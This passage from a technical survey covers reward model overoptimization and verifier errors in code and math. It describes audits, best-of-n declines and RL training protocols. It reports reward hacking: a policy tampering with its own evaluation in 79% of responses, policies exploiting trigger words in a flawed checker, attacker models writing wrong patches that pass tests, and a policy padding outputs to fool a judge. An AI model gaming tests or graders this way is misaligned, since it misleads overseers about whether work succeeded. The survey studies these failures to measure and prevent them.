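This mismatch matters little when researchers test an ORM, whose labels come from the same kind of answer check. It matters much more for a PRM, because the answer check counts a justified low score as a mistake. This could happen with about half of all right answers on problems like those Guo and colleagues studied.

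### Test suites accept wrong programs

For code, the checker is a set of tests, and it typically errs in the opposite direction, by accepting programs that fail on inputs the tests leave out. EvalPlus (2023) gave an early demonstration by expanding the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, about 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that the models' measured success fell by up to 28.9%. They also cite a study of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that longer tests rejected. When people inspected such samples, only about half were wrong, so the longer tests were also rejecting correct programs.

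The same trade-off appears in larger software tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's tests on its patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of this benchmark, which found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task look hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

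Rajan measured the opposite error on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model saw each bug report, the tests and the start of the correct patch, and tried to write a wrong patch that would pass. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, or 32.0% when it could not see the correct patch. Some of these differences are not mistakes, because bug reports often leave some behaviour open. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

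These percentages are the shares of tasks for which somebody found a wrong patch that passes. They are not false-accept rates, and a policy that isn't searching for such patches may rarely write one. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding model. Other models classified 6.9% of them as wrong fixes. This share of wrong solutions among accepted ones is closer to what a researcher needs, although no person checked the classifications.

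Repairing a test suite takes as much care as auditing it. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. Careful human repair helps, but wrong patches can still pass. SWE-bench Pro V2 came out after 404 engineer-hours of repairs, and a single attempt per setting still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

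A policy can also tamper with the tests instead of finding gaps in them. In *Steering RL Training*, the training environment let a submitted program interfere with its own evaluation. A 4-billion-parameter model almost never exploited this before training, but afterward 79% of its responses to evaluation problems did. More thorough tests would not have helped, because the program could replace them.

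### Correcting the observed accuracy

Suppose that a share $p$ of solutions is right. The checker accepts a share $1-b$ of these and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so the observed accuracy $q$ is

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

which gives

$$p = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With an observed accuracy of 0.60, a false-accept rate of 0.05 and a false-reject rate of 0.10, the true accuracy $p$ is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. Out of 1,000 solutions, 647 are right and 353 are wrong. The checker accepts 582 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, 600 in total. The result is fairly sensitive to the error rates. If the false-reject rate were 0.14 instead of 0.10, $p$ would be 0.68.

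If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the errors do little harm to a study of overoptimization. Each one-point change in $p$ changes the observed accuracy by $1-a-b$ points, here 0.85, so the curve looks a little flatter but peaks at the same n or training checkpoint.

But optimisation can change both rates. If we keep only the 600 accepted solutions, as happens when someone resamples until a solution passes, the observed accuracy becomes 100%, while the true accuracy is 582/600, or 97%. The checker accepts every remaining wrong solution, so $a$ has risen from 0.05 to 1. The old correction now gives an impossible accuracy of 0.95/0.85, or 112%.

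In an ordinary experiment the change is more gradual and harder to notice. The following (illustrative) figures hold $b$ at 0.10 and let $a$ grow:

| Optimisation | False-accept rate $a$ | Observed accuracy | Corrected with $a = 0.05$ | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Heavy | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

True accuracy falls as optimisation goes from moderate to heavy, but the observed accuracy and the fixed correction both keep rising. The correction makes the estimate worse because it adds back false rejects but doesn't subtract most of the false accepts.

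How fast $a$ grows depends on how the checker and the reward model are connected. If the policy trains directly on the checker's verdicts, every accepted error gets the full reward. If the reward model was trained on those verdicts, it may score accepted errors highly, and best-of-n then selects them. The risk is smaller when the checker is used only for measurement and the reward model has never trained on its verdicts, because $a$ then grows only to the extent that the reward model gives high scores to the same errors the checker accepts.

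The false-reject rate $b$ can also drift. A policy trained on a checker's verdicts learns to write answers in the form the checker accepts. If true accuracy stays at 65% and the false-accept rate $a$ stays at 0.05 while $b$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02, observed accuracy rises by about 5 points even though the policy solves no more problems.

### What happens when researchers inject checker errors into training

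The simplest experiments add random errors to an accurate checker. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP. In their main runs, they reversed the test results for all solutions to a problem at once, with a fixed probability. At error rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the run without added errors, and at 30% within about 2 points. But the validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at the 20% error rate includes a loss of 2.9 points.

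Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $1-2e$ times the clean one, or 0.6 times at an error rate of 20%. Training tolerates these errors because it still pushes in the right direction on average, only less strongly. Errors that hit individual solutions change the ranking within a group. At the same 10% rate, they did somewhat more harm than whole-group errors, although most of these comparisons are based on only one or two runs.

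Researchers disagree about whether random false accepts or random false rejects do more damage. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, injected both into training on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems of Cobbe and colleagues, and found false rejects more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code with the opposite result. With $1-a-b$ held at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when the false accept rate was higher and 16.0 when the false reject rate was higher, compared with 20.8 without errors. The experiment by Plesner and colleagues can't show which error does more damage, because swapping the two rates in their set-up doesn't change the distribution of advantages.

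Plesner and colleagues drew new checker errors each time a problem came up, so no way of writing a solution reliably got a wrong answer accepted. A real checker usually makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of answer, and a policy can learn to produce that kind. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such systematic errors into an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. With the original, error-free checker, their policies improved from about 20% to about 90% accuracy.

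They found three main outcomes:

- **Delay.** Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. So did false rejects of a common answer format, because the policy learned to avoid the format.
- **Plateau.** When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy stopped improving early. The false-accept rate reached almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every solution then earned the full reward, and the policy had nothing left to learn from.
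- **Collapse.** When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy wrote code with an invented result instead of working out the sum. Accepting any output with the word "Certainly" led only to a plateau, because the policy could put that word in front of correct work.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues computed the average true advantage of the outputs containing a trigger $t$ before training:

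$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that an exact checker would have given output $y$. Common triggers tended to cause collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with negative $C(t)$ usually disappeared during training and did no harm.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it rewarded the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

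Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work, so the flawed checker's false-accept rate still rose to 1. A correction based on the rate's original value would therefore have failed even though training succeeded.

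Persistent errors don't always harm the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study the false accepts that the original MBPP tests produce, instead of adding artificial ones. They report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The policy was hardly worse, but the training reward overstated the true reward by about 8 points.

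Arunkumar and colleagues argue that an audit before training can predict much of the outcome if it measures more than the error rate. They trained policies to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. For each flawed verifier, they measured whether it scored outputs too high or too low on average, and its selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two outputs (a tie counts as half). Verifiers that overrated outputs led to exploitation, while those that underrated them mostly weakened learning. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, with independent errors, the selection error is half the sum of the false-accept and false-reject rates, $(a+b)/2$. Because this counts both kinds of error equally, the audit also needs to report the direction of the error. The direction of the effect held up when the team repeated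 the experiment with other models and software, but the size of the damage did not.

### An audit procedure

The audit has to cover the solutions that optimisation produces, as well as those from the starting policy. A workable version has seven steps:

1. **Define the true reward.** Decide whether a right answer is enough or the reasoning must be sound too. Then fix the checker's version, settings and extraction rule for the whole experiment.
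2. **Try cases with a known verdict.** For math, submit each reference answer in several equivalent forms, along with near misses such as an answer that is off by one. For code, run the reference solution, which must pass, and then programs with deliberate faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes an automated version, in which a stricter checker runs on the same outputs and researchers inspect those that only the ordinary checker accepts.
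3. **Attack the checker.** Ask a strong language model for wrong solutions that pass, and confirm that they really are wrong. In Rajan's runs without the correct patch in the prompt, 31% of the passing "wrong" patches were in fact the correct fix. Report which attacker wrote them, since a stronger one finds more.
4. **Keep the gold separate.** Run the final tests where the submitted program can't alter them. Don't train the reward model or the policy on the verdicts of the checker that will measure the result.
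5. **Read samples at every stage.** At each value of n or training checkpoint, draw some accepted and some rejected solutions and have people judge them. If a share $u$ of the accepted solutions and a share $v$ of the rejected ones are right, then $p = qu + (1-q)v$. In the earlier example this is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.16, which again gives about 0.65. This estimate doesn't assume that $a$ and $b$ stay constant.
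6. **Spread the sample over many problems.** A checker that rejects one right solution to a problem often rejects the others too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among eight solutions to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight solutions to one problem carry about as much information as 1.7 solutions to different problems.
7. **Compare the uncertainty with the effect.** Reading 200 accepted and 200 rejected solutions in the example gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, and about 1.8 points for the difference between two stages, which is too much to confirm a two-point fall. With 1,000 of each, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.8 points.

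## Testing a reward model by reranking many samples

Reranking samples from a fixed policy is the least compute-intensive way to put optimization pressure on a reward model. Researchers draw a large pool of solutions to each problem, score each solution with the reward model, and verify it with a checker they have already audited. They can then use this one pool to compute best-of-n accuracy for every n up to the pool's size.

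### Computing the whole curve from one pool

Suppose the pool for one problem holds $K$ solutions, ranked from the lowest score to the highest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the solution at rank $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, estimate the accuracy of best-of-n on that problem as

$$\hat{V}(n) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{n}} \sum_{i=n}^{K} c_i \binom{i-1}{n-1}$$

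The sum counts the possible draws of $n$ solutions whose highest-ranked member is correct, and $\binom{K}{n}$ counts all possible draws. The solution at rank $i$ is the highest in a draw when the draw includes it and takes the other $n-1$ solutions from the $i-1$ ranked below it. The estimate is unbiased for every $n$ up to $K$. Solutions with equal scores each get the average correctness of the tied group, and the final figure is an average over all problems.

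The four solutions to the baker's problem in the GRPO example had ORM scores of 0.36, 0.40, 0.84 and 0.88, and only the one at 0.84 (solution A) was right. The formula gives:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n accuracy | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Pass@n | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

A second sample helps because A outscores the two clumsy solutions. At n = 4 the draw always includes the fluent wrong solution B, which has the highest score.

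Three other curves belong on the same plot. A random pick has the accuracy of best-of-1 at every n. Pass@n is the ceiling, and if $m$ of the $K$ solutions are right it equals

$$1 - \binom{K-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}$$

Majority vote returns the most common final answer among the n solutions. Its accuracy has no such simple formula, so researchers estimate it by drawing many random subsets. Majority vote needs no reward model, so a reward model that can't beat it adds nothing on that task. This comparison is mostly for math, because programs have no single final answer to count.

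The estimate becomes noisier as n approaches $K$ because it depends on fewer solutions at the top of each ranking, and at n = $K$ on only one per problem (if there are no ties). Gui and colleagues therefore resample the problems, keeping each problem's solutions together, and compute a 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the largest n. They widen the interval to allow for having picked the peak after seeing the curve, and report a decline only if the whole interval is above zero. They also prove that a pool of $K$ solutions can never rule out a decline at some larger n.

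### Counting the problems the reward model loses

Suppose researchers sample 400 solutions from a policy for each of 500 problems. The policy produces at least one right solution for 450 problems, and on 360 of those the reward model gives its highest score to a right solution. On the other 90, it gives its highest score to a wrong solution even though a right one was available. Those 90 are 18% of all the problems and 20% of the 450 that the reward model could have gotten right. The 20% is more useful for comparing results across policies, because it leaves out the 50 problems with no right solution to choose.

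Ordinary ranking error and exploitation both contribute to the 90. On some problems, right solutions are so rare that even a good reward model would probably not rank one first. If 1 solution in 400 is right, and the reward model scores it above any given wrong solution 99% of the time, the right solution ranks first only about 2% of the time (assuming independent comparisons). On other problems, many of the solutions are right, but a wrong one gets the top score because the reward model badly overrates it.

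Repeating the count at several values of n helps to separate the two. These figures are illustrative:

| n | Random pick | Majority vote | Reward model | Solvable | Lost | Lost, as a share of solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 330 | 340 | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 100 | 250 | 345 | 370 | 435 | 65 | 15% |
| 400 | 250 | 347 | 360 | 450 | 90 | 20% |

From n = 100 to n = 400, the loss grows by 25 problems. The rise in pass@n accounts for 15 of them, which ordinary ranking error can explain. Even with random scores, the loss would grow as pass@n rose, while accuracy stayed the same. The other 10 come from a fall in accuracy. Random scores would not cause this fall, because an extra sample would replace a wrong choice with a right one as often as the reverse. A net fall means that wrong solutions are overrepresented at the very top of the ranking. Since the winning score can only rise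 as n grows, this part of the loss is exploitation.

The count of 10 is a minimum, because gains on some problems can hide exploitation on others. Researchers can look for the hidden cases by sorting the lost problems by the number of correct solutions in each pool. If 150 of 400 solutions are correct and the reward model still chose a wrong one, the chosen solution is worth reading.

AceMath-RewardBench, released with *AceMath*, offers a ready pool for this kind of count. It covers seven math and science datasets, with 64 solutions to each problem, eight from each of eight language models. The standard test draws 8 of the 64 at random, keeps the one with the highest score, and averages over 100 such draws. Some results, with the loss worked out from the published averages:

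| Selection method | Average accuracy | Lost, as a share of solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Any right solution (pass@8) | 77.2% | 0% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 69.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.5% | 11.3% |
| Majority vote | 65.0% | 15.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 62.3% | 19.3% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 61.3% | 20.6% |

The two general-purpose reward models at the bottom do worse than a majority vote, although half of the training data for the Skywork model was math. The pool is a limited test of exploitation. It mixes eight policies, so a reward model can score higher by favouring the style of the stronger ones. And 64 samples will rarely include an error that the policies make once in a thousand solutions.

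### Why accuracy can fall when n is large

Take again a wrong solution that outscores every right one and turns up once in a thousand samples. The chance that n samples include at least one is $1 - 0.999^n$. Suppose that one problem in five has such a fooling solution, and that accuracy would otherwise rise slowly with n (the accuracies are illustrative):

| n | Chance of a fooling solution in the pool | Accuracy if none existed | Accuracy with them on one problem in five |
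|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 60% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 72% | 70.6% |
| 400 | 33.0% | 76% | 71.0% |
| 3,200 | 95.9% | 79% | 63.8% |

With few samples, incorrect solutions that fool the reward model hardly matter. Between 400 and 3,200 samples, they become almost certain to appear, while the extra samples add few new correct solutions.

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 samples fits this pattern. They partly remedied it by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions when there were 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when there were 3,200. The arithmetic above suggests why voting helps: a pool of 3,200 contains on average about three solutions that fool the reward model, which is enough to take first place but not to win a vote among 30. Voting gives less protection when many solutions make the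 same mistake, as they might with the answer 23 in the baker's problem.

A low average error doesn't prevent the decline. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least

$$(1 - e^{-3})\sqrt{\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{32}} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ bounds the reward model's mean squared error. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.08 at n = 100 and 0.17 at n = 400. The proof relies on a bad response that has a probability of at least 3/n, so n samples include it more than 95% of the time. An error confined to so rare a response adds very little to the average. This is a worst case, and real reward models may do much better.

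The risk also depends on coverage, meaning how often the policy produces correct solutions. If 5% of a policy's solutions are correct and one in a thousand is a wrong solution that fools the reward model, 59 samples include a correct solution 95% of the time and a fooling one only 6% of the time. If correct solutions are also one in a thousand, the samples are as likely to include a fooling solution as a correct one, however large n is. Best-of-n is therefore riskiest on hard problems, where people would most want to use a large n.

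Gui and colleagues derive a general condition for the decline. Let $Q(u)$ be the share of right solutions at score quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes solutions that outscore 99% of the others for the same problem. Then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards $u = 1$ as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies in the top 1% of solutions. Accuracy can fall as n grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere. If $Q$ falls only within the top 0.1% of scores, the decline in accuracy won't show until n is around 1,000. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing them doesn't affect the result.

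Score noise with the same normal distribution for every solution never makes $Q$ fall. The result changes if wrong solutions have more widely spread scores than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for normally distributed scores. Let right solutions have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones a lower mean $\mu_w$ and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Right solutions usually win when n is small. The highest wrong score grows faster with n, however, and catches up with the highest right score at roughly

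$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and means 2 points apart, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the means are 1.5 points apart, it drops to 90. The formula is too sensitive to its inputs to give more than a rough warning, and it doesn't account for how common correct solutions are.

### Whether the decline persists with stronger reward models

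In math, average accuracy mostly no longer declines as n grows, at least at the values researchers have tried. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 solutions to each problem in MATH500 and the GSM8K test set, and scored them with four recent reward models. None of the eight accuracy curves showed a decline that met their standard. With the Tulu-3 8B reward model, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at n = 64 and then fell by half a point, which could easily be chance. Accuracy did fall by 6 points when they gave this reward model the solutions without the questions. In *AceMath*, accuracy with the 72-billion-parameter reward model rose from 72.6% at n = 8 to 74.4% at n = 128.

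Average accuracy can keep rising in much larger pools. Yano and colleagues used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a policy. The problems were mostly math, with some competitive programming. They scored the responses with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Apart from the model they studied most closely, four have full published figures, and for these four, average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192.

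On the pairs that the researchers classed as reward hacking, the same reward model's accuracy peaked at 16.2% and fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192. This fall overstates the problem if they chose the pairs by looking at the same curves. When n is close to the pool's size, accuracy on each problem is close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the few highest-scoring solutions are correct. Problems picked because their curves fell will then show a steep fall even if the scores are random. A fairer test would pick the problems using half of each pool and measure the decline on the other half.

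In 71% of cases, right solutions had a higher mean score and wrong solutions had a larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, this guarantees an eventual decline. Most of these declines may occur beyond n = 8,192, gains on other problems may outweigh them, or the highest scores may not follow a normal distribution. We can't tell from the average curve which of these explanations is correct.

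The clearest remaining declines are in code. Gui and colleagues also analysed a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt, covering math, science questions, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks and compared the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32. The top four were correct less often than the whole pool in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with fuller tests. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. With three other models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, accuracy fell with every increase in n, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a single sample.

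Most of these reward models are older than the ones in the math experiments, so the difference between the math and code results may be partly due to their age. The fuller MBPP tests also reject some correct programs. If the reward models favoured those programs, some of the apparent harm would come from errors in the tests.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was a good predictor of whether limiting n would help. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a limit and the other half to test it. Ranking accuracy predicted whether the limit helped with an area under the curve of 0.97 (0.5 is chance), close to the 0.98 for the share of right responses at the top of the ranking. Both figures rest on only nine cases in which the limit clearly helped. Ranking accuracy may have done better here than accuracy on fixed benchmark pairs usually does because it was measured on the policies' own responses.

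Several selection rules are meant to keep the gains of a large n without the decline. On the six bad combinations, limiting n raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, but this requires checked answers for the task. Yano and colleagues avoid the need for checked answers by fitting two normal distributions to the scores, treating the higher one as the scores of correct solutions, and stopping once n passes the estimated $n^\star$. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, this saved 28% of the samples with almost no loss in average accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* replaces best-of-n with a more pessimistic rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses pessimism, with a single reward model that it doesn't retrain.

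### Weak tests as the proxy for code

For code, researchers can study reranking without a learned reward model by using a weak test suite as the proxy and a fuller one as the exact gold standard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this with HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The policy keeps writing programs until one passes the original tests, and the extended tests then check whether that program is correct.

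When tests pass some wrong programs, drawing more samples can't raise accuracy above a ceiling. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of a policy's programs are right and another 3% are wrong but pass the tests. The first program to pass is then right only 40% of the time, no matter how many samples the policy draws. On an easy task, where 60% are right and 1% are wrong but pass, the first program to pass is right 98% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings, and that some couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited samples.

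Accuracy never falls in this set-up, because the search stops at the first program that passes. More attempts can make the result worse only if a wrong program does more harm than no program. The researchers scored a right program as 1, no passing program as 0, and a false accept as a penalty. With a penalty of 4, submitting a program is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The hard task above then has a value of 0.4 − 4 × 0.6, or −2, and the easy one about 0.92. The policy usually solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further sampling mostly adds false accepts on hard ones. At this penalty, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with free computation.

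False accepts rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Some programs failed the extended tests only because they handled an ambiguous case differently, for example by raising an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. The researchers expected this to affect all models about equally but did not test it.

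### Using the scores to guide a search

Best-of-n uses the reward model once, after the solutions are finished, while a step-guided search uses it after every step. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which the policy writes a set of candidate first steps and the reward model keeps the $b$ best. The policy then writes several continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until there are $b$ complete solutions. A mistake by the reward model does more harm here than in best-of-n, because the search can't return to a promising start after dropping it. If each round has a 2% chance of dropping every start that could have led to the right answer, the chance of this happening within eight rounds is about 15%.

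Yu and colleagues compared this search with plain sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using 7-billion-parameter policies. One scorer was a PRM, and the other was an ORM that predicts the chance of success after every step. They measured the share of problems with at least one right solution, which is pass@n for plain sampling. The search had the advantage with a single solution but lost it as the number grew. The table shows the search's lead over plain sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems of three difficulty levels:

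| Scorer | Complete solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| ORM | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison favors the search, which generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept, while plain sampling generated only the finished solutions.

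To find the cause, the researchers sampled 4 or 16 completions from each partial solution and counted it as promising if any of them reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the ORM-guided searches that failed, the policy had written promising partial solutions at some step and the ORM had kept none of them. These percentages are approximate, because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck, and all 16 completions can fail from one that sometimes succeeds. Increasing the number of candidates at the first step, up to 256, gave more problems a promising candidate, but it helped only slightly and sometimes made the scorers' selections worse.

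At 32 solutions, the search loses coverage, which is different from the decline seen in best-of-n. Its solutions all grow from the few starts that the reward model scored highly, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes, while 32 independent samples are more varied. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the right solution at the end. If the same reward model picks it, ranking errors reduce accuracy again, so a full test should report both the search's coverage and the accuracy of the solution it selects.

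## Testing a reward model by reinforcement learning

Reranking only exposes errors that the policy already makes. Under reinforcement learning, a kind of solution too rare to appear in any reranking pool can grow to dominate the output. The test needs a separate training run for each reward model, and the outcome also depends on the training settings and the starting model. Control runs help separate their effects from the reward model's.

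### The training protocol

1. **Set aside unseen problems.** Train on one set of problems with known answers and evaluate on another, because accuracy on the training problems can rise through memorisation alone. Where possible, the evaluation problems should be newer than the policy's own training data.
2. **Train on the proxy reward alone.** Report whether the reward model sees the reference answer.
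3. **Log the exact reward for every solution.** A training step with 64 problems and eight solutions to each yields 512 verdicts. Log the length, the number of steps and the amount of repetition too, because these can change before accuracy does.
4. **Continue past the peak.** Evaluate at regular checkpoints, carry on after the proxy reward levels off, and report the last checkpoint as well as the best one.
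5. **Train a second policy on the exact reward.** Everything else stays the same, so this run gives an idea of how much the policy could have learned.
6. **Train a third policy on a random reward.** This run measures how much accuracy rises when the reward carries no information about correctness.
7. **Repeat with other seeds and another family of models.** Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A run without exploitation may only mean that the policy never found the error.

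The exact-reward run matters most when the proxy looks successful. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K. In some runs a rule-based reward checked the answer and its format. In others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced the answer check and graded each solution from 1 to 5, with the right answer in front of it. Accuracy on the test problems came out as follows:

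| Source of the reward | Restraint on the policy | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule-based check | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based check | KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Rule-based check | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| Judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

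Without any restraint, the larger policy collapsed under the judge, as its own results show. The smaller policy improved from 3.0% to 20.7%, but its shortfall is clear from a comparison with the rule-based run, which reached 52.1%. It probably started so low in large part because it failed to follow the answer format. In the smaller policy's run with the judge, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy ended up filling its output with brackets and invented HTML tags.

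The KL penalty rescued the larger policy but made little difference to the smaller one, and it cost the smaller policy 8 points under the rule-based reward. Gradient regularisation, the alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose, maximises

$$J - c\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and $c$ sets the strength. The idea is that exploits are often narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy loses the reward, and the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. In the unrestrained judge run the gradient grew just as the exploitation began, so its size may serve as a warning on problems without known answers. The method offers no protection against an error that covers a broad, flat region of outputs.

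The exact-reward run is a reference point, not a strict upper limit, because training on the exact reward can also go wrong. In a run on MATH with a rule-based reward and no restraint, accuracy on the hardest categories fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

### Why accuracy can rise under a random reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the proxy reward used in training was a good one.

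Suppose a reward model raises the same policy's accuracy by 25 points. This is 86% of the 29.1-point gain from the exact reward. However, random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and subtracting that from both gains lowers the share to (25 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 47%. The second figure is fairer, although it assumes that the effect of training on random rewards and the effect of an informative reward simply add up.

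Random rewards should cancel out on average, since good and bad solutions are equally likely to get a positive advantage. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. The bias comes from clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by more than that, GRPO ignores further pushes upward but still applies pushes downward. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the reverse. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can only block downward pushes on it, and likely tokens become more likely.

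Qwen2.5-Math models often write their reasoning as Python-like code without running it. For these models, solutions written this way tend to be more accurate. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the work, reports that about 65% of solutions used this style before training and over 90% did after training with spurious rewards.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Gupta and Joshi list two rival explanations, contamination and the strength of the starting model. The evidence for contamination is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. The argument for the starting model's strength is that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that some models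 outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, which is how widely the policy spreads its choices. Its training problems are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, so the researchers doubt that contamination explains their results.

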